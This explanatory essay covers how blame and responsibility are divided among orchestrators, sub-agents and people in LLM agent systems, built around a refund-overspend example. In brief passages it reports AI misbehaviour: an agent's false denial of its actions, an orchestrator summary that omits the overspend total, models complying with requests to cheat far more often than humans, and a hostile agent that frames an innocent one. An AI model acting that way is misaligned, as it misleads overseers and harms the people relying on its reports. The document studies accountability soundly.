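An action can also have effects through other agents' later decisions, which the first agent may have been unable to predict. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) simulates a clinician who accepts an AI system's recommendation, after which the treatment fails. Overriding the recommendation would have had an 82% chance of success, but part of that effect would have come through the AI system's later recommendations. If the clinician couldn't have foreseen those, the paper suggests assigning the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all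 of it. A similar argument could apply to the research sub-agent, since its error broke the budget only because of how the orchestrator later handled the limit.

### Blame for failing to coordinate

The payment sub-agents could have kept within the budget together, but none could have done so alone. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) addresses this problem with an example of 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten overfish, all the fish die. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, so each sees no point in holding back, and the fish die. Judged individually, each fisherman has almost no blame, even though the group killed the fish.

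Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group and ask how much coordination would have helped and what it would have cost:

group blameworthiness = fall in the probability of harm × (N − extra cost) ÷ N.

N sets how heavily cost counts, and the group's score is the highest that any feasible plan produces. The fishermen's blameworthiness is high if they could easily have agreed on a fine for overfishing, and close to 0 if no two of them speak the same language.

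Suppose the three payment sub-agents could certainly have prevented the overspend by sharing information, and N is 100. With a shared message channel, sharing information might have a cost of 5, which gives a group blameworthiness of 0.95. Without one, an awkward workaround might have a cost of 95, which gives a score of 0.05. The lower score is closer to the truth in the refund case, because each sub-agent had a fresh context and no record of the others. Only the orchestrator, or the developers who could have built a shared counter, had an easy way to coordinate the sub-agents.

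Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members. It is the only method that meets three requirements: the shares add up to the group's total, an agent's share doesn't depend on its name, and an agent that contributes more to every possible group never gets a smaller share. The second requirement means that three identical payment sub-agents would each get a third of the group's blameworthiness.

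In one example, five members of a seven-person committee vote against a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Even a member who voted for the bill can have a blameworthiness of 0.022, because she could have joined in pressuring the others. Among those who voted against it, a member who could have switched at a cost of 500 has a blameworthiness of 0.120, compared with 0.073 for one whose cost was 2,000.

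The first requirement can also be challenged. The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility doesn't always divide among its members, just as no single ingredient supplies a fixed part of a stew's flavour. The overspend is somewhat similar, since it came from a copied limit combined with an inflated list. Calculating the orchestrator's share as €2,300 doesn't prove that it caused any particular €2,300 of the overspend.

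### How the model affects the answer

Changing what an agent could have done instead can change its share as much as changing what it did. In the refund model, the best a payment sub-agent could have done was withhold its own payments. But it might have asked the orchestrator whether the €5,000 was a share or the whole amount. If that question would have led the orchestrator to divide the limit for all three sub-agents, any one of them could have prevented the overspend. Each payment sub-agent's degree of responsibility would then rise from 1/2 to 1, and its Shapley value from 0.10 to 0.20, the same as the orchestrator's.

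The list of variables has a similar effect. The model leaves out the employee, though nobody would have paid anything without the employee's request. If the employee is added, with the alternative of making no request, the other agents' degrees of responsibility stay the same. But the orchestrator's Shapley value falls from 0.35 to 0.27, because the shares must still add up to 1.

Omitting a variable can also make a model wrongly blame an agent. Sharma simulated payment agents in a system where messages could arrive late, out of order or not at all, and planted the cause of each loss. A method that could vary only the agents' actions couldn't identify message faults as causes, so it attributed $114,383.40 of losses from those faults to the agents. If the retailer's file search had always shown the outdated policy first, a model without a variable for the search would wrongly blame the research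 sub-agent in the same way.

The calculation also requires an assumption about what the other agents do in the imagined cases. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that any agent not held to its actual behaviour does its best to prevent the harm. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time. The Shapley values are 0.64 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so the vehicle with the better chance of stopping bears more responsibility. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked, and the method assigns it to neither vehicle.

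This is reasonable for vehicles, but "doing its best" is harder to define for a language model. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that keeping or removing a set of agents doesn't fully define what the calculation measures, because agents pass on, reuse and transform one another's messages. "Without the research sub-agent" could mean that the orchestrator gets no list, a list from another model, or the same list with correct amounts. If it gets no list, it might stop or work out the refunds itself. An investigator should therefore publish the alternatives they assumed along with the shares, and preferably show how the shares change under other plausible assumptions.

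### The cost of an exact answer

An exact Shapley value requires the outcome for every possible combination of agents. Five agents have 32 combinations, which is manageable, but an orchestrator, a research sub-agent and 20 payment sub-agents have more than four million. If each combination required ten replays to average out the model's randomness, the calculation would take more than 40 million replays, which is impractical.

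Simple cases need fewer tests. The payment sub-agents, for example, are interchangeable, so only the number that paid matters, and the 22 agents have just 84 different cases to test. Shah's replay tool instead samples the orders in which steps could join. For the artificial failure that took two wrong steps, it estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, a total of 0.89 compared with the correct 0.91. More samples improve the estimate but take more computation.

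Chockler and Halpern prove that their measure is also hard to calculate in general, because the search for the smallest set of changes can become very large. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) approximates the measure with a fixed amount of computation, using a search method common in game-playing programs. On three card games, this method almost always beat simpler searches. But Triantafyllou and Radanovic found that when part of what determined a result is hidden, such as randomness that nobody recorded, a good estimate may be impossible even with unlimited computing power.

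Exact shares may not be worth calculating when the goal is repair. Sharma's Shapley calculation needed an average of 280.1 replays per episode. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose repair removed the loss needed an average of 2.3, and it found a complete repair every time. In the refund case, that search would stop after finding that repairing either the policy or the limit prevents the loss, which would tempt the retailer to repair only one. A company that needs shares quickly can set them in advance by rule.

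### Causes that did nothing wrong

The employee in the refund case has a degree of responsibility of 1, even though the request was sensible. Chockler and Halpern state that their measures leave out intentions and the merits of the alternatives, both of which matter for moral judgement. An agent can also have a degree of 0 despite acting poorly. Under the current policy, the orchestrator's copied limits would have led to no overspend, so its degree would have been 0.

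A hostile agent can make an innocent agent a cause of harm. Du and Chen tested a hostile agent that sends a harmful command only if the victim's ordinary message is present, and otherwise behaves well. The harm would not occur without that message, so the victim counts as a cause under the but-for test. In 600 simulated incidents using this trick and a similar one, the victim's degree of responsibility was always 1.

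Du and Chen's remedy is to assess causation and breach of duty separately, and to hold an agent culpable only if it both caused the loss and breached a duty. None of the 600 victims had breached a duty, so the system cleared them all. The result depends heavily on which duties the company has declared. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. An agent's share in causing a loss is therefore not enough on its own to justify making someone answer for it.

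### What researchers have tried on language models

Du and Chen provide the most direct test so far. They built a team of language models to solve school mathematics problems, with a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. They introduced faults and calculated degrees of responsibility by replaying the runs. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator had not carried out a declared duty that would have prevented the failure. In those cases, a method that can identify only one responsible agent would have missed the other.

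They then compared several methods by how far each one's figures were from the correct ones:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language model reading the trace | 0.589 |
| Testing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Du and Chen's system, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

The "correct" figures are degrees of responsibility adjusted for breaches of duty, which is what Du and Chen's system calculates. Some of the gap between the last two rows may therefore reflect a different definition rather than a worse method. With the smallest model they tried, Shapley values were more accurate. The time for an exact calculation doubled with each additional candidate cause, and the system could handle about eight causes within a one-second limit.

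Du and Chen's test of simulated accidents with no culprit is more persuasive. Language models reading the record blamed someone in every run, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer. Their system blamed nobody in any of the 300 cases. A retailer that asks a model to divide up the blame should expect it to blame someone even when nobody is at fault.

*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to estimate each agent's importance to the system from logs, then multiplies that importance by the improvement predicted if the agent had performed normally. The full method found the faulty step in up to 36.2% of runs. The resulting scores help identify an agent that may be at fault, but they aren't shares of a loss, and they rely on simulated corrections.

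Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues used a language model as a planner that told two other agents which objects to collect and deliver in a simple grid world. They forced one of those agents to pick up the wrong object, and the planner responded by changing its instructions. When they divided the part of the effect that passed through the agents' later actions, they attributed all of it to the agent carrying the object and none to the planner, because the planner couldn't move anything itself. The orchestrator in the refund case also made no payments and acted only by writing prompts, so a retailer that applied this division to its own agents could easily overlook the effect of the orchestrator's instructions.

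## Whether the people who delegated remain morally responsible

By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the employee is as much a cause of the overspend as the orchestrator, but few people would blame the employee for that alone. Someone is morally responsible for a harm when others can fairly blame them for it or fairly ask them to explain it.

### How far control and knowledge reach

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if the person helped cause it, had a real choice among alternatives, and either knew the relevant facts or was at fault for not knowing them. The conditions of control and knowledge go back to Aristotle, who excused acts done under compulsion or in ignorance. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) treats causation as a threshold that a person either passes or doesn't. The degree of responsibility then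 depends on how freely and knowingly the person acted.

Several people and companies stand behind the refunds, at different distances from the payments:

| Who | What they controlled | What they knew or could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The wording of the request, and whether to use the orchestrator at all | That €5,000 was the total, but probably not that three sub-agents would be paying |
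| Retailer | The payment key, the policy files and any cap on spending | That an outdated policy was on file and that the agents shared a key |
| Framework developers | What a sub-agent inherits from its creator | That sub-agents start without the parent's conversation, but nothing about refunds |
| Model provider | The model's general habits | That models sometimes drop requirements when they reword a task |

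People further from this run knew less about it and had less control over it. But the people furthest from the payments had the most control over which kinds of mistake could happen. The employee could have reworded one request, whereas the framework developers could have built a shared spending counter for all their customers.

Thompson argues that executives can also be blamed for a subordinate's mistake they didn't specifically foresee, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By this standard, a developer who knows that sub-agents start with a fresh context should expect some spending limits to lose their meaning when an agent passes them on. But a customer service employee has no obvious reason to know how sub-agents get their instructions.

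### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, it can seem that none of them is responsible for it. Thompson (1980) described this as the problem of many hands, with government officials in mind. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. Many people contributed to the harm, each in a limited way.
2. None of them controlled the whole process or knew everything the others were doing.
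3. People are responsible only for what they controlled and knew, or should have known.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm as a whole, although people produced it.

In 1980, Thompson proposed judging each official by what that official caused, knew and was free to do. He rejected the usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the whole group, because they distort what responsibility means.

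This requires being strict about excuses such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused a manager at the retailer for approving the shared key, it would also excuse any other manager who approved it, and nobody would be responsible for the key. Another excuse is that the person had no choice. Thompson replies that officials who say this usually did have a choice, but only among poor options. A manager who had to launch the refund system by Friday may not have had time to give each agent its own key, but could perhaps have capped the orchestrator's spending.

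Judging people strictly has limits, because their faults can be tiny compared with the harm. One person left an old file in a folder and another accepted a default setting, and neither seems to deserve blame for €8,500 of harm. Thompson proposes giving named people the job of finding and correcting weaknesses in how an organisation works, so that if they neglect it, everyone knows whom to blame next time. They need to be independent of the people they oversee and to know the organisation well, but these requirements can conflict because much of the necessary knowledge comes from colleagues.

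AI agents add to the problem of many hands. Solozobov (2026) argues in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that a chain of command limits this problem in human organisations but not among agents. An orchestrator has authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. This describes the payment sub-agents well but fits the orchestrator less well, because it could have caught the overspend without seeing their reasoning.

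### The responsibility-gap argument

The problem of many hands arises even when every contributor is human. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, published in 2004, argued that learning machines create a different problem, in which there may be nobody to blame at all. His argument has six steps:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they can sufficiently control.
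2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal use and the manufacturer for defects.
3. A learning machine's behaviour isn't fixed in advance, because the machine changes its own rules as it works.
4. The manufacturer therefore can't predict what it will do in a given situation, and the operator often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has more information.
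5. So for some of the machine's actions, neither has enough control to be justly held responsible.
6. Society won't give up such machines, so these cases will become more common.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could show that the lift's learning method was sound and that nobody could have predicted this delay.

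The third step doesn't quite fit the refund case. The language models in most current agents don't change their parameters during a task, although an agent may save notes that affect later tasks. A weaker version of the step is still plausible, because nobody wrote the orchestrator's behaviour line by line, and that behaviour depends on whatever text the model reads.

The move from the fourth step to the fifth is more doubtful. A manufacturer that can't predict a particular error may still be able to predict errors of that kind and limit the damage they do. Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. In the refund case, it is close to the main point. The retailer couldn't have predicted that the orchestrator would copy this limit into these three prompts, but it could have predicted that an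 agent with an uncapped payment key might overspend.

The argument is stronger when everyone has taken reasonable care. Suppose the retailer had tested the system thoroughly, kept its policies current and capped the spending, and a sub-agent still lost €200 in some new way. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias notes that society already has ways to spread the cost of accidents that have no culprit, such as insurance and taxes.

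Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. The last concerns people's awareness of their duty to prevent harm. The division is useful because one gap can exist without the others. Even if nobody were culpable for the €200, somebody at the retailer could still owe the customers an explanation, and somebody could still have the job of preventing a repeat.

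### Where responsibility can rest instead

One reply to Matthias is that responsibility can rest on the decision to delegate. Someone who delegates a task to an agent may have little control over what follows, but they had full control over whether to delegate it and with what access and safeguards. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but we blame them for setting out exhausted. The same reasoning applies to a manager who gave the orchestrator an uncapped key. It applies much less to the employee, who used a tool the company supplied for this purpose. It also doesn't cover harms that nobody could reasonably have expected when they delegated.

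Responsibility can also come with a role that someone accepted beforehand. Under U.S. aviation rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even if the autopilot does most of the flying. A retailer could likewise name an owner for its refund agents, so that everyone knows in advance who is responsible. This is fair only if the owner has enough information and authority to prevent the harm, including the ability to see the agents' prompts and change their permissions.

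The third candidate is a group, such as the retailer as a whole. Blaming the company avoids exaggerating anyone's small mistake, and the company is best placed to pay compensation and make changes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* raises the difficulty of blaming a group without being unjust to members who didn't directly cause the harm. Thompson accepts that organisations should face sanctions, whether or not they can be moral agents, but objects to blaming only the organisation, because then either every member is equally guilty or every member is excused.

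These replies are compatible, and in the refund case they give several people something to answer for. The manager should explain the key, whoever maintained the files should explain the old policy, and the company should explain why nobody was watching the total. That looks more like too much responsibility than a gap. Blaming the manager doesn't make whoever maintained the files any less to blame, because moral responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided.

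### Whether the software itself could be responsible

On the standard view, the orchestrator can be faulty but not morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that understands moral reasons, could have acted on them and is a suitable target for blame. Writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a machine can't take over responsibility from people because it can't suffer, so punishing it would serve none of the purposes of punishment.

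Critics think this is the wrong test. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a program can be a source of moral good or evil without having a mind, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts on its own and adapts. In their terms, such a program could be accountable, and people could correct or delete it, without being responsible in the sense of deserving blame as a person does. Companies are also a problem for Sparrow's view, because people often blame them even though they can't feel pain. A defender can answer that companies consist of people who understand the blame and can respond to it.

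Language models make the question harder than it was in 2004, because they can discuss moral reasons fluently and explain themselves when asked. Matthias counts explaining one's intentions and beliefs as part of responsibility. But the false denial that OpenAI disclosed shows that an agent's explanation may not match what it did. An investigator can still judge the people involved without settling the question. A manager who gives a careless human assistant an uncapped company card is still at fault when the assistant overspends, and the same would be true if the orchestrator were a moral agent.

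### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

When responsibility for a failure is unclear, people usually find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how that blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over the automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

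In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early news reports blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made it worse, but they were acting on wrong information in a control room other people had designed, and management had ignored known faults in the equipment.

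The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a closer parallel to the refunds, where the payment sub-agents stayed within their limits. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they mishandled the stall that followed. Under certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot enough time to take over. By that standard the autopilot hadn't failed, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

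Suppose the retailer had required the employee's approval before any payment, and the orchestrator had sent this summary: "150 late deliveries found. Refunds calculated. Each payment agent is within the €5,000 limit. Approve?" Every statement in it is true, but it omits the total, which is €13,500. The employee approves, and the log now records that a named person agreed to the payments. Anyone who reads only that entry will conclude that the employee authorised the overspend.

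The employee could have refused the request but had no information that gave a reason to. Blaming the employee would therefore be unfair and would leave the copied limits in place. If the summary had included the total of €13,500, missing it would have been careless, though more excusable if 60 such requests arrived every day. Whether the approval step is a safeguard or a crumple zone depends on what the summary contains and how much time the employee has to read it.

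The operators of a failed system don't always become its crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who had no way of seeing the malfunction. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiry had traced the malfunction to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators described the software's failures two months later. A log that someone can read on the day of the loss therefore protects an employee better than one that takes months to reconstruct.

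### Experiments on delegating to people and machines

Experiments can measure whom people blame, but not whom they should blame. A study of delegation between humans shows that the two can differ considerably.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for everyone, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the two receivers, or could leave the choice to the second player. One of the receivers could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others, and the researchers used this punishment as a measure of blame.

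| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, and second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated to a die, which produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating cut the first player's punishment by more than two-thirds. First players seem to have expected this, since 56% of them delegated when the receivers could punish, compared with 17% when the receivers couldn't. When groups played ten rounds, the receivers didn't learn to punish delegators more, and delegation became more common.

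Some leniency is justified, because a first player who delegates at least leaves a chance of a fair split. But the die produced the unfair split 40% of the time, and second players chose that split equally often. Delegating to a person was just as risky for the receivers as delegating to the die, yet it was punished less than half as much. The receivers knew the die's odds but had to guess the second player's, which may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably because they had another person to blame.

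An intermediary can attract blame without having real power. In an experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2013), an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair outcomes still received more punishment than when the first player chose directly instead of delegating. An employee who can only approve a batch of refunds now or later may be in a similar position.

Delegating to a machine can also make it easier to ask for something wrong. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so that they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it:

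| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The less explicitly people had to ask for a lie, the more of them cheated. Their vagueness is a poor excuse, because most people in a separate check correctly predicted how a program trained on each set of examples would behave, and deliberate ignorance is not an excuse under Thompson's criteria. A manager who tells an orchestrator to "minimise refund costs" could likewise benefit from customers being underpaid without ever instructing it to underpay them.

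With written instructions, participants asked language models to cheat about as often as they asked people to, but the models complied more often. Across the die-roll task and a second task about paying tax, human agents told to cheat fully did so roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money, while the models did so roughly 60% to 95% of the time. Köbis and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so current rates could be quite different. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on the specific form of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions. In a delegation tree, the orchestrator would also have to keep that ban when rewording the instructions.

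### Blame in chains that include AI

Three studies from 2026 examine how people divide blame between humans and AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read about an AI system that makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

| Version of the story | User | AI |
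|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| User asks for money, and a language model plans the hack and directs a second component to do it | 28 | 70 for the model, 79 for the component |

The last version is closest to an orchestrator with a sub-agent. The user made the same innocent request as in the second version, but describing the AI as two parts cut the user's blame rating from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party separately, so adding a component didn't automatically lower the user's rating. Mentioning a developer who had skipped the safety tests also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. The ratings come from different groups of participants and a single invented story, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cases.

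If the effect is real, it gives companies a bad incentive, because an orchestrator that splits a task among more sub-agents could make the person who gave the task seem less blameworthy, even though that person's control and knowledge stayed the same. But when the user explicitly ordered the hacking, splitting the AI made no significant difference to the user's blame.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Consistent with this, when Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI asked for money and a human decided to hack, participants blamed the human far more than they had blamed the AI for the same decision. The employee might therefore get more blame for working with an orchestrator than with a colleague, and less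 if the orchestrator used many sub-agents. None of these studies tested both effects together.

In the third study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. They first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36% of them gave some to the AI. After learning that software can't bear blame, they divided the fault again without the AI. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user instead of all going to the company. The facts were the same both times, so the users who received more blame had no more control or knowledge than before.

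## Rules for charging a fault to the orchestrator or the sub-agent

A company that runs thousands of agents needs a fixed rule for deciding which agent to charge with a fault, rather than the case-by-case judgment that jurors can use. Software can't pay damages, so charging a fault to an agent means changing how people and other programs treat it. They may lower its trust score, take away permissions, keep its operator's deposit, or make its developers repair it before it runs again.

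*RAILS* (De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) combines several of these in one example. It proposes a clearing system, a neutral service that decides whether an agent did what it agreed to do and what should happen to the money. In the example, a company hires a coding agent to fix a bug for $1,500, and the agent's side puts down a $500 deposit. The agent fixes the bug but adds an outside software library without the approval its contract requires. The service releases $1,300, holds back $200 for the cost of removing the library, and keeps the deposit locked during a 24-hour appeal period. The agent's record gains one completed job and one violation, and its score for following the rules on libraries drops by a point.

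A fault has to be charged to something that lasts. Payment sub-agent 2 exists for only a few minutes, so lowering that copy's score would change nothing. The score would have to belong to the definition from which the retailer creates its payment sub-agents, or to the company that supplies them. Even then, a supplier can escape its record if it can register a new definition with a clean score.

### Charging the creator

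*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that keeps trust scores for people, agents and automated services. Each starts with 50 points out of 100, loses points for misbehaviour and slowly regains them. The software deducts 3 points for trying to use a tool outside the permitted list, 10 for leaking data and 15 for trying to access another organisation's data. It labels an agent "risky" below 40 points and "blocked" below 15.

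When a sub-agent misbehaves, KYA deducts points from the orchestrator that triggered it. Quadri states that the sub-agent loses none, which would leave a faulty sub-agent with a clean record. But in a later example in the same paper, both lose points.

The rule is meant to prevent an orchestrator from keeping a good score while its sub-agents cause harm. KYA also charges the orchestrator in advance. Each agent has a separate risk score based on its tools, data and permissions, and an orchestrator's risk score rises if it delegates to risky agents. In an example about a bank's loan system, this adds 8 points to the orchestrator's risk score.

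Quadri tested the rule on a simulated attack in which a compromised sub-agent spreads harmful influence to an orchestrator that looks clean. The orchestrator lost 3 points per incident, becoming "risky" at the fourth and "blocked" at the twelfth. These results follow from the starting score and the penalties, so they confirm that the software applies its rule but don't show whether the orchestrator deserved the charge. Quadri acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the weights in KYA's risk scores against real incidents.

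In the refund case, KYA would probably charge the fault to nobody. The payment sub-agents used a permitted tool, stayed within their written limits and leaked nothing, so none of the standard signals would fire. The research sub-agent also had permission to open the file it used.

Suppose the retailer had added a check that blocks any refund taking the run's total above €5,000. The first 55 refunds of €90 would go through, and the check would stop the other 95. Each blocked action takes 2 points off the orchestrator's score, so the score would fall below 15 after 18 of them. The orchestrator's one mistake would be counted again for every blocked refund. A retailer using such a score would do better to group the signals that come from a single decision.

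A hostile sub-agent could also use the rule against its orchestrator. Four data leaks would take the orchestrator from 50 points to 10, even if it had chosen the sub-agent carefully and given it sensible instructions.

Gabison and Xian (2025) raise a different objection in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, arguing that placing liability only on the orchestrator gives nobody an incentive to improve the sub-agents. They are writing about legal liability, but the argument also applies to trust scores. If an outside supplier built the research sub-agent, charging the fault only to the orchestrator would leave the supplier's reputation intact, and other retailers would keep using a sub-agent that picks outdated files.

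The objection is weaker if the orchestrator can choose among suppliers. An orchestrator that loses points because of a bad sub-agent has a reason to replace it, and the supplier then loses business. But the orchestrator, or the people who run it, has to know which sub-agent failed, and the threat of replacement does little if one supplier dominates the market. The objection mostly disappears when a single company builds both agents, because the same developers can repair either one.

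Gabison and Xian suggest sanctions tied to each agent's identity, with trust scores based on its performance in its area of expertise. An arbiter could refuse actions from an agent that misbehaves often. They note that the platforms where agents work together would have to support the scores. Otherwise, a sub-agent with a poor record at one retailer would look new at the next.

They also draw on an idea from the economics of law that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident with the least effort or expense. By that test, the orchestrator is at fault for the copied limit, because it only had to divide by three. The research sub-agent is at fault for the outdated policy if the current version was available. Otherwise, the people who maintain the files are at fault. A rule that always charges the creator would also blame the orchestrator for the outdated policy, which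 would be wrong.

### Dividing the charge by how much was delegated

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes splitting responsibility according to how much authority each agent received. The delegation degree, α, ranges from 0, where the sub-agent only makes a recommendation, to 1, where it acts without review by its creator or a human.

In a chain of k agents, let α₁ be the degree of the first delegation, α₂ that of the second, and so on. The accountability weight of agent j is

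wⱼ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αⱼ × (1 − αⱼ₊₁),

and the last agent, which delegates to nobody, has the weight

wₖ = α₁ × α₂ × … × αₖ.

Each agent receives a share from above, keeps the part that it didn't delegate and passes on the rest. Suppose the employee delegates to the orchestrator with a degree of 0.9, and the orchestrator delegates to a payment sub-agent with a degree of 0.8:

| Who | Calculation | Weight |
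|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) | 0.18 |
| Payment sub-agent | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Total for the agents | | 0.90 |
| Kept by the employee | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |

The agents' weights add up to 0.90 here, not to 1 as Sun says they always do. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel and leave α₁, so the total is 1 only if the first delegation is complete. The missing 0.10 is the share the employee kept, and a company that rescaled the agents' weights to 100% would erase it.

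Sun also gives a ceiling for any one agent's weight:

1 − (1 − the largest degree)ᵏ.

In this example, the ceiling is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. This is correct but not very informative, since every weight includes α₁ as a factor and so can't exceed 0.9. The ceiling also approaches 1 as the chain gets longer, so it does little to prevent one agent from bearing nearly all the responsibility.

The formula has a bigger problem when applied to the refunds as they happened. Nobody reviewed the orchestrator's work, and it reviewed none of the payments, so both degrees are 1. The orchestrator's weight is then 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, and the payment sub-agent's is 1. The agents that followed their instructions are charged with the whole fault, even though the orchestrator copied the limit. An orchestrator could therefore avoid being charged with any later fault by not reviewing its sub-agents' work.

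The research sub-agent is on a different branch. It only recommended amounts, so its degree is 0, and the orchestrator would get the full weight for accepting them. Sun defines the weights for a single chain, so the retailer would have to decide how to combine this result with those for the three payment chains.

The weights don't measure causation. They depend only on the degrees, so they would be the same if the orchestrator had divided the limit correctly and a payment sub-agent had ignored it. Sun nevertheless suggests using them after an incident to find the agent with the largest share of responsibility. They show who had the authority to decide, which is useful, but not who made the mistake.

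The delegation degree seems more useful for preventing harm. Sun's system is mainly meant to lower it automatically as risk rises. In the planned medical test, for instance, a degree above 0.70 counts as unsafe when a patient is severely ill. A retailer could require review once a batch of refunds passed a certain total. The first version of the paper reports no experiments. One planned test would check the ceiling on 10,000 random chains, but that would verify only the mathematics, not whether the weights are fair.

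### Accepting responsibility or asking again

A third rule, which Tomašev and colleagues call a "liability firebreak", requires an agent to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. At a set point in the delegation chain, the agent must either take full responsibility for everything below it or stop and ask the person for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as executing a financial trade or sending an email outside the company.

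In the refund case, the natural place for a firebreak is just before the orchestrator creates the payment sub-agents. If the orchestrator stopped there to ask the employee and included the €13,500 total in its request, the employee would have a chance to prevent the overspend.

The fresh authority also has to come from the user. Claude Code already marks a sub-agent's report as not carrying the user's authority, so an orchestrator shouldn't treat a sub-agent's "go ahead" as permission. That convention determines only whose instructions count, not which agent is charged with a fault.

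If the orchestrator went ahead without asking, it would be responsible for all the payments, including the effects of the outdated policy. This resembles KYA's rule, but the charge wouldn't depend on a misbehaviour signal, and everyone would know in advance who would bear it.

"Full responsibility" means little unless a person or company is liable for the software. If the retailer runs every agent, it would only be promising to compensate itself. The rule is more useful when an outside firm runs the orchestrator, because the firm could include the risk in its price and recover money from its own suppliers. That would partly answer Gabison and Xian's objection, since the supplier of a bad sub-agent would eventually pay.

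Tomašev and colleagues describe contracts that could support such rules. Each contract would pair a requirement with a way to check it and an automatic penalty for a breach. It would also protect the agent taking on the work, with compensation if the task is cancelled and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. Under their proposal, an agent could delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely, and would otherwise have to split the task further. For example, "use the policy file with the latest date" is easier to check than "work out fair refunds".

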